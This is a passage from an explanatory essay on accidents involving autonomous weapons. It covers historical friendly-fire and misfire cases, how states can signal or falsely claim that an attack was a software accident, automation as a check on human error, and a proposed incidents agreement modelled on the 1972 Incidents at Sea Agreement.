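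Forces targeted by mistake sometimes fire back before anyone can explain the error. On 25 March 2003, according to FlightGlobal, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it. An expert quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* suggested that the pilot may have mistaken the radar for an Iraqi missile site. No soldiers were hurt. Over a disputed sea, B's pilots could react just as quickly to A's drone, and an apology an hour later would be too late to prevent the first exchange of fire.

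A government that blames a machine also has to show that its claim is true. Horowitz notes that signaling that a software accident was really an accident is hard. Investigators may be unable to tell from wreckage whether a person ordered the shot, and a government can alter its records before sharing them.

The value of claiming an accident depends on how often a government that attacked deliberately would make the same claim. Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that A's attack was an accident, and that A would always say so if it were. If A would also claim an accident after every deliberate attack, B's estimate stays at 50%. If A would make the false claim after only 20% of deliberate attacks, the claim raises B's estimate to about 83%. A can therefore make its claim more believable by also doing something it would be less willing to do if it were lying, such as grounding its drones.

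The American response to the second Patriot shoot-down shows what such a step could involve. The Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence, and no Patriot fired again during that phase of the war. A rival could tell that a similar order had taken effect if A's armed patrols disappeared from the area. But A would be reluctant to ground them in a crisis, when it might need them most.

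A state that blames its software for an attack may not calm its adversary, even if the adversary believes the excuse, because the state is admitting that it could not control its own weapon. The American experts surveyed by Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg thought retaliation was more deserved when AI was involved.

In March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. India blamed a technical malfunction, but months later dismissed three air force officers for failing to follow procedures. Pakistan demanded a joint investigation but did not retaliate. The missile killed nobody, so the case shows only that a nuclear-armed rival can tolerate a harmless accident even if it doubts the explanation.

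States could also falsely claim a malfunction. A could have a drone damage one of B's radars, call it an accident and watch how B responds. If B accepts the explanation, A has learned something with few consequences and may try again. Horowitz and colleagues add that a third party could hack an autonomous weapon to make two rivals fight. If A's weapon were hacked, A could truthfully deny ordering the attack but might be unable to prove it.

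### Where automation could reduce error

People also make mistakes, and some kinds of automation could prevent them. Horowitz and colleagues point out that software does not get tired or distracted, and that automation has helped make air travel much safer. Automation could also sort warning data faster, help operators recognise false alarms and keep communications working under attack. Leaders who could see more clearly that no attack was under way would have less reason to fire first. The Vincennes case supports this argument, because the ship's computer held evidence that could have saved the airliner.

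The comparison with air travel is limited because airlines can learn from millions of similar flights, but nobody has data from a real surprise nuclear attack to train warning software on. Designers would have to use simulations, which might leave out the unusual event that causes the next false alarm.

They also have to decide whether a false alarm or a missed attack is the worse error. Horowitz and colleagues report that American officials worry most about false alarms, while Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack. Software designed to miss almost no attacks will usually produce more false alarms.

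These cases suggest that software is better used to check a decision to fire than to make one. A program on the Vincennes could have warned the captain that the target was climbing. A Patriot crew with a fuller picture of the airspace could have questioned the classification of the Tornado. If a weapon could fire only when both the software and an informed person classified the target as hostile, either could prevent the other's mistake. Requiring both would slow reactions and make missing a real attack more likely, which armies might accept on a peacetime patrol but not during a missile attack.

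### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Better design would reduce mistakes, but it would not help a rival understand what had happened when one occurred. This is the main argument for Horowitz's proposed agreement on autonomous incidents. Its model, the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, set rules for American and Soviet ships and aircraft that met at sea and gave the two navies regular contact. Horowitz thinks the 1972 agreement only slightly reduced the risk of accidental conflict.

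States would share information about their deployments and also notify rivals in ways that stop an accident from escalating. For the drone patrol, A could tell B in advance where its armed drones would fly and how B's pilots could avoid seeming hostile. The two sides could also agree beforehand whom to call after a wrongful shot, which records to exchange and how long A's drones would stay grounded. These details go beyond Horowitz's outline, but they address the problems that made the earlier accidents hard to explain.

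Lin argues that states could not reliably verify an agreement limiting military AI, because satellites cannot detect software and inspectors could be misled about what it does. This would be less of a problem for an incidents agreement, because neither side would have to give up a capability. B could check whether A had announced a patrol or grounded its drones, even if it could not check the drones' software.

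Secrecy could still keep the agreement weak. Horowitz warns that sharing information might reveal a weapon's abilities or help a rival improve its own weapons, so the United States could be especially cautious with China. The two countries' new channel for AI incidents could be a starting point. Horowitz expects an incidents agreement to work best in peacetime. In a war, A would have little reason to tell B where its drones were, and B would have little reason to believe that an attack was a mistake.
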